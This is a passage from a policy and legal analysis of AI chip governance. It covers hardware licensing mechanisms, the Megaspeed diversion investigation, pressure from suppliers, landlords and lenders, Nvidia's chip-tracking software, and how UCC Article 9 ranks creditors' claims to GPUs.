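*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that such mechanisms could enlarge the market, because governments might allow sales they would otherwise forbid. That would help buyers who cannot get the chips any other way, but buyers who can already import them freely would take on the new risk and gain nothing. Nvidia has little left to lose in China, where its data-centre revenue was near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The commercial cost would depend more on countries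 such as Malaysia, and giving them a share in signing the licences would reduce it.

The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the key, for instance by refusing to renew a company's licences because its owner supported the opposition. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". Besides joint approval, they favour rules that apply to everyone over decisions about particular owners, and a way for authorities to prove which licences they have issued or withheld.

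They also propose a baseline of permitted uses that no authority could withdraw, which they compare to a bill of rights. It might cover small clusters and approved models running with specified safeguards. A company that lost its licence could keep serving customers with an approved chatbot but could not train a large new model. However, an authority could not reliably correct the baseline later, so the chips would keep running an approved model even if it turned out to be dangerous.

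A government unwilling to accept these risks could choose the version that only verifies claims. It could then learn that a developer had exceeded a limit, but would need help from courts, suppliers or the data centre's host to stop the chips.

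## Pressure through suppliers, landlords and lenders

A government that cannot punish a chip holder may still have power over the companies the holder relies on. A cloud company in Malaysia needs new chips, software updates, floor space, electricity and loans, and many of the firms that supply these do business in the United States. Any of these firms can require its customers to register, or drop a customer whose records look false. The holder can keep using the chips it has, so most of this pressure takes effect only when the holder next needs something.

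| What the holder needs | Who can withhold it | When the holder feels the loss | What the holder still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Manufacturer and server makers | At the next order | Every chip already delivered |
| Updates and repairs | Manufacturer and server makers | As faults and security flaws build up | Installed software and working chips |
| Space, power and cooling | Host | When the contract ends, or at once if the host cuts the power | The chips, which it can move |
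| Credit | Lenders | At the next payment from the loan, or on default | Chips it has bought, subject to the lenders' claims |

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office put its 2024 purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia.

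The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible violations of export controls. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes the later steps, drawing on a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued in November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

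It is unclear how far Nvidia's ban cut off Megaspeed's supply. The letter from Cotton's office says Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says it kept buying chips after the ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered two of its subsidiaries. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that shipping records reviewed by Reuters show the Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, with a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte among the suppliers. The letter and McGuire could both be right if Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia but kept buying finished servers from other companies.

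Accounts of the chips' location also conflict. Cotton's office, citing a press report, wrote that American officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia. In early 2026 Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found apparently unused server racks and no GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official told the newspaper that investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

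Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different account in late 2026. He said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A count of deployed GPUs could be accurate and still omit chips that Megaspeed had never installed.

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed documents that record $13.3 billion in contracts and other arrangements. Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026) notes that some of these overlap, so the total does not measure completed sales. The documents name Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, as a customer for computing power, but they do not show any hardware reaching China.

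Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Singapore's police found too little evidence that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had made false statements when buying servers. They did give her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, and are still investigating the company. The gap between imports and installed chips gives investigators good reason to ask for an explanation, but the missing chips could be in storage or in another country.

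### Two landlords and the Entity List

Megaspeed's landlords acted without waiting for a court ruling. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns, told its lenders in a memo that another cloud company, Zenlayer, would replace Megaspeed at its Malaysian site. Zenlayer took over all 68.4 megawatts reserved for Megaspeed, enough to power tens of thousands of H100s. Bridge gave no reason in the memo, but people familiar with the decision told Bloomberg that it acted because of the American investigation. The decision probably cost Bridge little, because it already had a new tenant.

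The US government put Megaspeed on its Entity List nine months later, on 23 November 2026. By then the case had become a scandal because Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained publicly that Commerce had not yet listed the company, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce also listed six other companies, including Apex and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

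BIS will normally refuse suppliers a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover. McGuire argued that the listing would have little effect because it lacks a footnote that extends such bans to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that a BIS spokesperson rejected this and said exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made. BIS has the better argument, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The missing footnote may still matter for less powerful chips.

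The listing does not require these companies to give up their chips or their landlords to evict them. Yet on 24 November the Singapore company DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia. DayOne promised to finish within 90 days, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Operators have about as long to get a licence under the new remote-access rule.

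DayOne had commercial reasons to act quickly. It had paused a multibillion-dollar US share offering, and people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that it would have to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back.

The legal risk to hosts is less certain, but it also encourages caution. Robson (2025) warns in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* that a foreign data centre may be liable under US export rules if a tenant brings in restricted chips or sanctioned users, even if it supplies only the building. Malaysia's investment authority will also advise data centres not to house or serve the seven listed companies, according to *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*.

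However, eviction can make chips harder to find, because a tenant that owns its servers can move them to an unrecorded address. When Bridge replaced Megaspeed, it was unclear what would happen to the Nvidia servers at its sites. A regulator looking for diverted chips should therefore ask the host to switch them off and keep them in place until inspectors have counted them. The host would need a contract or court order allowing this.

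### Loans that import American export law

Lenders can require a foreign company to promise to follow a rule that does not directly bind it. In 2025, JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed about $120 million to a $2.8 billion loan for Bridge's Malaysian facility, according to The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China*. Megaspeed had service contracts at the site, and after Bridge removed it, American banks tightened the wording of the loan documents. A Freedom Bunker post that draws on Bloomberg reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms on US export controls and the Entity List to a $6.6 billion loan that Bridge was seeking. The terms could let the banks declare a default if a violation was discovered.

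A foreign court would not normally enforce a BIS penalty against Bridge, but it could enforce a loan contract in which Bridge had promised to follow BIS's rules. Lenders can build such a promise into a loan at three stages:

1. Before paying out any money, they can require proof that the borrower has the licences it needs.
2. During the loan, they can require the borrower to obey export rules and report changes in who uses the chips.
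3. After a breach, they can demand early repayment and, if the borrower cannot pay, claim the collateral.

The third stage can apply even if the borrower has done nothing wrong. GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, was seeking a $300 million loan to buy chips for a Thai data centre that would serve the Chinese company Tencent. One proposed term would make GMI repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*.

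Lenders have the most power before they pay out a loan. Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Nvidia is helping to develop, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September 2026 but has not drawn any of it. Its lenders now want to know whether it can legally receive the chips and rent them out remotely, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). They can wait for an answer. Once a borrower has spent the money, calling a default may leave the lenders with chips that are hard to sell. NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips* reports that some older loans may already breach their terms, which could mean losses for the lenders.

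The banks are also asking data-centre companies who uses their chips. Some are telling Singapore's financial regulator what they find. But each bank sees only its own borrowers, and no regulator has every bank's findings.

This caution also affects borrowers who have not been accused of wrongdoing. Five banks paused work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, which planned to serve ByteDance, and one bank declined a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, which serves Alibaba. Analysts at S&P expect lenders and data-centre operators to stay cautious even if the United States withdraws the new rule, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*.

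### Registration as the price of early supply

When chips are scarce, a supplier can offer registered customers earlier delivery. Cloud companies that become Nvidia Cloud Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Southeast Asian companies seeking partner status must now sign up for Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software. The software remained voluntary outside the partner programme, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

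An honest company has good reason to accept. If it can rent out 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each, for example, getting them 90 days sooner could bring in about $6.5 million (1,000 × 2,160 hours × $3). The software is free, so the main drawback is letting Nvidia see more of the business. A company that plans to resell the chips in China would have much more to lose by registering. The offer also loses its value if chips become plentiful, because an unregistered buyer would then get them just as quickly.

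On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that they can show BIS auditors where their chips are. This turns an incentive into a condition of doing business, at least formally. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not set a start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* says that it has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

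Nvidia has also imposed conditions on whom its customers serve. It reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of approved buyers and told cloud providers to keep at least 51% of their computing services for customers outside China. The 51% condition is much looser than the remote-access rule, under which renting 758 H100s to Chinese customers is enough to require a licence from BIS. A provider with 36,000 H100s at one site could rent 17,640 of them to Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's condition.

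Suppliers can also weaken the incentive to register by treating all customers alike. In late November, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nobody has said whether the halt is temporary. While it lasts, registering won't help a cloud company in Johor get new servers any sooner.

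### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia can change its order of preference whenever it likes. The GAIN AI Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have set part of that order by law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes a provision that would have required chip companies to prioritise American firms before selling chips overseas. Eastland describes the Act's purpose more narrowly, as giving American companies first claim on chips before they could go to China. Under either description, an American cloud company would have come before a Chinese one that wanted the same 10,000 chips.

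To enforce this, officials would have needed to know which American orders were still unfilled, and whether the buyers wanted the chips or had ordered them only to hold a place in the queue. A register of chips already delivered would not have contained that information.

Nvidia led lobbying against the measure, with White House support, and Congress left it out of the defence law for fiscal 2026. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, but told Banks he did not recall saying so.

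Nvidia now says it has always supported "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The Act would have favoured a narrower group, and Nvidia's statement gives no buyer a legal right to be served first. Banks's newer bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block certain sales to China instead of ranking buyers.

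Priority in a sales queue also applies only to chips that haven't been delivered. An American company could be first in line for Nvidia's next 10,000 chips and still have no claim to Nvidia chips already running in Malaysia.

### When the holder can do without them

DayOne gave in because it wanted loans, investors and tenants with a legal supply of chips. A neocloud that already has 36,000 H100s and no plans to grow could lose its partner status and still use all of its chips. It would not soon need to replace many of them, since about 29,000 would still work after four years even at CNAS's estimated failure rate of 5% a year.

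A holder that needs more chips can look for another seller. The documents Reuters examined show Speedmatrix ordering 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership links to the Chinese company Inspur. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 19,000 H100s. Nvidia told Reuters that it was finishing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. A manufacturer can pressure dealers by refusing to supply them, but only once it knows which ones to drop. Holders can also buy from Huawei, which has no reason to enforce Nvidia's conditions.

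Customers with enough money can provide funding in place of banks. The Megaspeed documents list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The deposit is more than four times the size of the loan that the banks paused for Aolani.

American pressure is weakest when both the host and the lender are in China. The rack of Nvidia chips that Bloomberg traced to a Shanghai data centre was collateral for a loan from a local bank. A second company described an Nvidia server at the same site when it obtained 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The American export ban did not deter either lender. But Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally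 shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Pressure on that customer might have worked, because it still needed foreign suppliers.

### A register run by the seller

If most neoclouds outside the United States join Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia will have something close to a chip register without a legislature creating one. Nvidia can also act faster than a government. It stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before Commerce listed the company. But banks and landlords couldn't check Nvidia's no-sell list because it wasn't public. In the autumn of 2026, Huang publicly described his dealings with Megaspeed as "completely normal", although no one has reported that Nvidia had taken the company off its no-sell list.

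Nvidia also has a financial interest in its customers. Its Singapore subsidiary had $104 billion in revenue in 2025, though this includes some sales in Taiwan and China. Nvidia has offered loan guarantees and promised to rent computing power to help some cloud companies raise money. If one of them turned out to have sent chips to China, Nvidia could lose a customer and have to cover part of its debts, which would give Nvidia a reason not to investigate these companies closely.

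Customers have little protection against mistakes. Legal 500 warns that a supplier can cut off a company with no official notice and no entry on a government list. A company on the Entity List can at least read the government's stated reason and apply for a licence. A neocloud that Nvidia wrongly suspects may have to persuade Nvidia's staff that it has done nothing wrong, and it will struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere in the meantime. A supplier could also use Fleet Intelligence's data on how busy each chip is when negotiating prices or deciding which cloud companies to back.

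Other governments have no automatic access to these records. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has had to urge Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, even though many of the chips are in his country. The software is meant to support American audits and covers only Nvidia's chips. A Malaysian register that relied on it would miss any Huawei or Google chips and would depend on a foreign company's willingness to share.

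A statute could correct some of these faults while still letting Nvidia act quickly. It could require all chip suppliers to report sales and suspected diversion in the same form, forbid them to use customers' data commercially, and let customers appeal to an independent body before a suspension becomes permanent. Malaysia could allow chip imports only if it gets access to the records for chips on its territory. Nvidia would probably accept that condition from a large market, but a small country that needs the chips more than Nvidia needs its business would have trouble insisting on it.

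## Creditors with competing claims to the same chips

A company that borrows to buy AI chips usually pledges them to its lender, which can sell them if the company stops paying. Other creditors may claim the same chips, such as a second lender to which the company also pledged them, or a hosting provider that the company owes money. In the United States, commercial law ranks these claims mostly by date, but the date of an entry in a chip registry would not count.

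### Three chip-backed deals

Lambda, an American cloud company, closed a $926 million loan on 27 August 2026 to buy GPUs for one customer with a strong credit rating. According to BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*, the lenders' security covers the servers, related equipment and the revenue from them. Lambda must repay the loan by the end of 2030.

In March CoreWeave, a larger competitor, had announced a loan facility of up to $8.5 billion. A special-purpose company, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII LLC, both owns the GPUs and borrows the money, according to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026). Repayment depends on a contract with Meta for computing capacity, and the loan matures in 2032.

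SpaceX's $43 billion deal is a lease, and Morales reports that SpaceX must pay the lessor, Saturn Funding Trust, for five years even if the chips break or become obsolete. American courts may treat a lease like this as a disguised loan if the customer cannot cancel it and its term covers the rest of the equipment's useful life. Lawyers and engineers who work on AI data center projects generally expect GPUs to last three to four years, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026). A careful lessor would therefore give public notice of its claim, as a lender does.

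Lenders hope to be repaid without having to sell the chips. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes security over hardware as a "belt and braces" addition to customers' contracted payments, some of which chip manufacturers guarantee. The ranking of creditors' claims to the chips matters when those payments stop.

### Filing and possession

The rules come from Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has enacted with small variations. New York's version is a useful guide because large loans often choose New York law. A lender acquires its place in the ranking in two steps:

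1. The borrower signs an agreement that describes the collateral, and the lender provides the money. This creates a security interest between the two of them.
2. The lender perfects the interest, which makes it good against third parties. It usually does so by filing a financing statement, a short public form that names the borrower, the lender and the collateral. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-310* gives this general rule and its exceptions.

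Perfected claims rank by the date of filing or perfection, whichever came first, under the New York State Senate's *Priorities among Conflicting Security Interests in and Agricultural Liens on Same Collateral* (2014). A lender can file before it lends and still rank from the filing date. A perfected claim beats an unperfected one, even if the unperfected claim is older.

A lender can also perfect by taking possession, as a pawnbroker does. The lender does not have to move the goods, because under the New York State Senate's *When Possession by or Delivery to Secured Party Perfects Security Interest* (2025), a third party that has them can sign a statement that it holds them for the lender. Possession gets no special priority, so a lender that collects a rack of servers in March still ranks behind one that filed in January.

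Filing works better for chips because the borrower can keep using them. One financing statement can cover all of a company's equipment, including chips it has not yet bought. The statement normally lasts five years, so if CoreWeave's lenders filed in March 2026, they would have to renew before the loan matures or risk losing their priority.

### Why digital assets are different

The order of priority can reverse when the collateral is a controllable electronic record, a category that may include cryptocurrencies and some other digital tokens. New York's rules for these records took effect on 3 June 2026. Under them, a lender with statutory control outranks one that only filed, even if the filing came first, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. If lender A files against a company's bitcoin in January and lender B obtains the private keys in March, B has priority. If the collateral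 were H100s and B had taken possession of them in March, A would have priority because it filed first.

Statutory control requires the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record, to stop others from doing so, and to transfer these powers. The last two powers must be exclusive, but the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026) allows some sharing. For example, a lender may be able to hold one of the two keys needed for a transfer, provided a third party holds the other and the borrower cannot act alone.

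None of this applies to practical control of a chip, because a chip is not an electronic record. The ability to shut down a cluster remotely would not improve a lender's rank among creditors. Hardware licences probably do not change this. In Petrie's design, each licence is an electronic file that works on only one chip, so its holder could not transfer the benefit to another chip's owner. Even if such a file qualified, a claim to it would not extend to the chip.

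### Tokens that represent chips

A lender might try to bring chips under the digital rule by issuing tokens for them. In *GWRTs* (2025), the crypto-lending company USD.AI describes a scheme that treats data centres as warehouses and issues tokens as receipts for the GPUs inside. An owner deposits a token, borrows against it, keeps earning money from the GPUs, and gets the token back when it repays the loan.

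USD.AI bases the scheme partly on a claim that the new digital rules in Article 12 of the code explicitly include electronic documents of title. These are electronic versions of papers, such as warehouse receipts, that entitle their holder to goods. The claim is wrong, at least in New York, where the definition of a controllable electronic record expressly excludes these documents (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). The New York City Bar Association (2023) described the same exclusion. Article 7 has a separate control rule for these documents (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 7-106*).

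The tokens may also not be warehouse receipts. A warehouse stores goods for a fee, while a data centre powers, cools and connects machines that are in use. A court might decide that the host was supplying a service, or that the borrower had never handed over possession of its servers. A borrower that keeps chips in its own building would have an even weaker claim to be a warehouse.

If a token is a valid receipt, its effect depends on whether it is negotiable, meaning that the warehouse must deliver the goods to whoever holds the receipt. An older official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* describes title to such goods as "locked up in the document". Under the New York State Senate's *Perfection of Security Interests in Chattel Paper, Controllable Accounts, Controllable Electronic Records* (2026), a lender that perfects its claim through a negotiable receipt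 outranks one that later perfects directly against the goods while the receipt is outstanding. If the receipt is non-negotiable, a lender can perfect its claim by filing against the goods or notifying the warehouse.

However, a new receipt does not normally override the claim of a lender that had already perfected its security interest. The New York State Senate's *Document of Title to Goods Defeated in Certain Cases* (2014) protects that lender unless it accepted that the receipt would be issued or had entrusted the goods to the borrower with authority to store, ship or sell them. Lender A should therefore make the borrower promise not to deposit the chips in exchange for receipts.

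A token that is not a receipt may count as a controllable electronic record, but B could own the token outright and still rank behind A for the chips. The New York State Senate's *Priority of Security Interest in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record* (2026) gives a lender with control of the record first priority in the record itself. The New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible* (2025) generally preserves existing claims to other property that the record represents.

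Certain rights to payment are an exception. If a cloud customer promises to pay whoever controls a particular record, control of that record can give a lender first claim to the payments. That lender might then have first claim to a cluster's rent but only second claim to the cluster itself.

### One cluster and three claimants

Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 H100s in 125 servers. The host's staff run the machines in a locked hall, and the cloud company cannot enter without them. Three creditors have claims:

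- Lender A files a financing statement in January that covers all the company's equipment, and lends it $15 million.
- Lender B lends $8 million in March. The host signs a statement that it holds the servers for B, so B has possession.
- By June the company owes the host $2 million in fees, and the host refuses to release the servers.

The company then defaults on everything, and the servers sell for $20 million after costs. A takes its full $15 million because it filed first, and B gets the remaining $5 million. The host gets nothing from the sale because possessing the servers does not give it a security interest. It has an ordinary debt to collect from whatever else the company owns.

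B's position depends on the host having possession of the machines. In many colocation buildings, tenants enter freely and maintain their own machines, and a court might find that the tenant still possessed them. B would then be unperfected unless it had also filed, which costs little. The host was also free to refuse B's request for a signature.

The table shows how the $20 million would be divided under different facts. P is another lender, to which the company owes $10 million.

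| Change to the example | Order of payment | A | B | Host | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | $15m | $5m | $0 | – |
| P financed the chips and filed in time | P, A, B | $10m | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| P financed the chips but filed late, before B's loan | A, P, B | $15m | $0 | $0 | $5m |
| The host has a possessory lien | Host, A, B | $15m | $3m | $2m | – |
| The host puts its lien behind A's claim only | A, host, B | $15m | $3m | $2m | – |
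| The host waives its lien entirely | A, B | $15m | $5m | $0 | – |

P is a **purchase-money lender**, which means it lent the money that bought these chips. The New York State Senate's *Priority of Purchase-money Security Interests* (2025) gives such a lender priority over an earlier filing if the lender perfects its interest within 20 days of the borrower receiving the equipment. If the servers arrived on 1 February, P would have until 21 February. The rule helps borrowers because A's filing against all future equipment could otherwise discourage anyone else from financing new chips.

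The deadline is stricter for inventory, which includes goods that a company leases to others. P must perfect before the borrower receives the chips, and must also notify A in advance. A cloud company that sells computing time is probably using its chips as equipment, but one that leases whole servers to customers may be holding inventory. P can avoid a dispute over which rule applies by filing and notifying A before delivery. If the server maker also sold the chips partly on credit, its claim for the unpaid price would come ahead of P's.

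**A host's lien.** Some statutes and court-made rules give a business, typically a repairer, a lien, which is a right to keep goods until it is paid for work on them. The New York State Senate's *Priority of Certain Liens Arising by Operation of Law* (2014) puts such a possessory lien ahead of security interests unless the statute that created the lien expressly provides otherwise. This rule only ranks existing liens, so a host would need another law that gives it a lien for supplying space, power and cooling.

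Priority also depends on the state. Colorado reverses the default, so a possessory lien there comes first only if the statute that creates it expressly provides for that (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 4-9-333*). The lien lasts only while the host has possession, so an unpaid host has a strong reason not to release the servers.

Before advancing the money, a lender can ask the host for a landlord's waiver, in which the host gives up any lien or ranks it behind the loan. If the chips sell for $20 million, A receives its full $15 million with or without the waiver, and the host's lien reduces what B receives. The waiver helps A only if the sale brings in less than $17 million.

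The cloud company might sell the servers to someone who knows nothing about the loans. Under the New York State Senate's *Buyer of Goods* (2014), a buyer in the ordinary course of business, such as a shop customer, takes goods free of the claims that the seller's lender has on them. NextGen Financial Services Report's *The extraordinary rights of non ordinary course buyers* (2019) explains that the seller must be in the business of selling goods of that kind and that the sale must not be in bulk. A cloud company clearing out old GPUs will usually fail the first condition, so the buyer would own servers that A could still take, unless A had agreed to the sale.

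If the borrower were instead a server dealer, an ordinary customer would take a server free of A's claim, and A would have to pursue the sale price. But this rule does not cut off the claim of a lender that has possession, so B's claim would survive the sale if the host still held the server for B, even though possession could not put B ahead of A.

This protection also covers only loans taken out by the immediate seller. If the cloud company had sold the chips to a dealer without A's permission, the dealer's customer could still lose them to A. The customer would also have to search for loans under the names of earlier owners, and may not know who those owners were.

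Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-321* similarly lets a customer who leases the machines in the ordinary course of business keep its lease despite the claim of the lessor's lender. But a remote user may have only a service contract, so it would need a separate promise from the lender that its work could continue after a default.

### Getting paid

A is first in line, so it has the right to the first $15 million from a sale, but it still has to reach the servers and sell them. The New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default* lets a lender repossess equipment, or disable it where it stands, without going to court, as long as the lender does not breach the peace.

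Clifford Chance's *Enforcing Security Interests under Article 9 of the UCC* (2009) says that the code does not define a breach of the peace and that the loan agreement cannot do so either. A lender acting without a court order also may not bring police to help. If the host's guards refuse entry, A cannot force its way into the hall and will need a court order.

Disabling equipment is useful when it is too heavy or awkward to move. A lender with administrator access might lock a cluster remotely. But that would stop the work of the customers whose payments repay the loan, so a lender would usually prefer to bring in another operator and keep the chips running. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-A-525* gives lessors a matching right to repossess or disable equipment.

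Time costs money because GPUs lose value quickly. Quinn Emanuel reports that CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years, while some analysts expect a useful life of only two to three. Rents for H100s had fallen by roughly 70–90% between 2023 and March 2026. Suppose the 1,000 H100s cost $40 million, at the $40,000 each that CNAS assumed, and lose the same amount of value every year:

| Assumed life | Value after two years | Loss per day |
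|---|---|---|
| Six years | $26.7 million | $18,000 |
| Four years | $20 million | $27,000 |
| Three years | $13.3 million | $37,000 |

With a six-year life, the chips would cover both loans. With a three-year life, they would not even cover A's.

These losses give the host bargaining power even without a lien. If the chips last four years, a 73-day dispute costs as much as the host's whole $2 million bill. A may therefore pay the host to end the dispute, although the host ranks last. The best time to prevent this is before the loan, when the host wants the tenant's business. A good waiver would let A enter the building for a fixed period after a default and require the host to keep the power on if A paid the current fees.

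The sale brings its own delays. According to Clifford Chance's 2009 article, every part of it, including the method, time and price, must be commercially reasonable, and uncertainty about what this means is lenders' largest source of liability risk. A lender generally has to notify the borrower first. It can always bid at a public auction, but it can buy at a private sale only if the goods have a recognised market or widely published standard prices. Used GPUs may not qualify, because their sellers often negotiate prices individually. A valid sale removes A's claim and all lower-ranking security interests, so the buyer would not have to deal with B.

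If the borrower files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops creditors from seizing or selling its property without the court's permission. A keeps its rank but has to wait, though it can ask the judge to lift the stay or to make the borrower compensate it for the chips' falling value. Perfection is especially important in bankruptcy because the trustee can usually set aside an unperfected security interest and leave the lender with an ordinary debt.

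Special-purpose companies are supposed to keep the chips out of an operator's bankruptcy. If the operator originally owned the chips, its transfer of them to the company must be a true sale. Quinn Emanuel warns that a court could instead treat the transfer as a loan and return the chips to the operator's bankruptcy estate. The lenders would then face the delay they had tried to avoid.

### When the government wants the chips

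A government that seizes smuggled chips need not rank behind A and B in the same way. Suppose the cloud company illegally ships half its H100s abroad in February, after A's loan but before B's, and American agents recover them in May.

If a court convicts the company, the United States can take the company's interest in the chips through criminal forfeiture. The government's claim dates back to the crime. A can object that it already had a better right in February. B lent later, so it must show that it gave value and had no reasonable cause to suspect that the chips were subject to forfeiture. The host has no claim to these particular chips unless it has a lien.

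The government can also bring a civil case against the goods without convicting anyone. Federal law has a general defence for innocent owners, including lenders with recorded security interests. An owner that discovers the crime must do what can reasonably be expected to stop it. But this defence does not apply to forfeitures under a 1917 law on illegal exports, so even an innocent lender might have to ask the government to release its share. A's protection could therefore depend on which law prosecutors used.

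Checking the borrower would help a lender in either kind of case. If a chip register existed, a lender that checked its collateral against the register before lending would have good evidence of its innocence, though it would look careless if it ignored a mismatch. Lenders would want access to the register for this protection, whether or not it affected how their claims ranked.

Forfeiture also requires the government to get hold of the chips. Berlinski names Shanghai Innovation Bank as the lender that accepted a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips as collateral. A Chinese court might well uphold the bank's claim, and American agents could not easily interfere while the rack stayed in Shanghai. But if the bank tried to sell it abroad, the rack might enter a country that would help the United States seize it.

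Export controls can limit a lawful lender too. If A repossesses chips in Texas and sells them to an American buyer for use there, nothing leaves the country. A lender that sold the chips in Malaysia to a local cloud company would probably need a licence under BIS's rule of November 2026. It is less clear whether it would need one just to take possession, especially if the chips stayed in the same hall with the power off.

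In other countries, the buyer's intended use can determine whether a sale needs a licence. The 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A sale to a buyer in Norway that planned to rent all of them to a Chinese developer would therefore need a licence. If the licence decision took 90 days, the chips would lose about $2.5 million in value during the wait, assuming they depreciate over four years. Buyers who do not need a licence may also offer less if they know that their competitors do. A lender should therefore value the collateral by what the buyers it could legally sell to would pay.

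### Making a chip register rank claims

A regulatory chip register would list the cloud company as the owner of the 1,000 H100s and give the host's address. It might also list the loans, but that would not perfect the lenders' security interests, because New York law requires a financing statement unless an exception applies. If A reported its loan only to the chip register and B filed a financing statement, B would come first.

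Officials index financing statements by the borrower's name, while a chip register would list chips by serial number. A financing statement may also describe the collateral only as "all assets", so someone offered a used H100 could not search the statements for its serial number to find out whether a lender had a claim.

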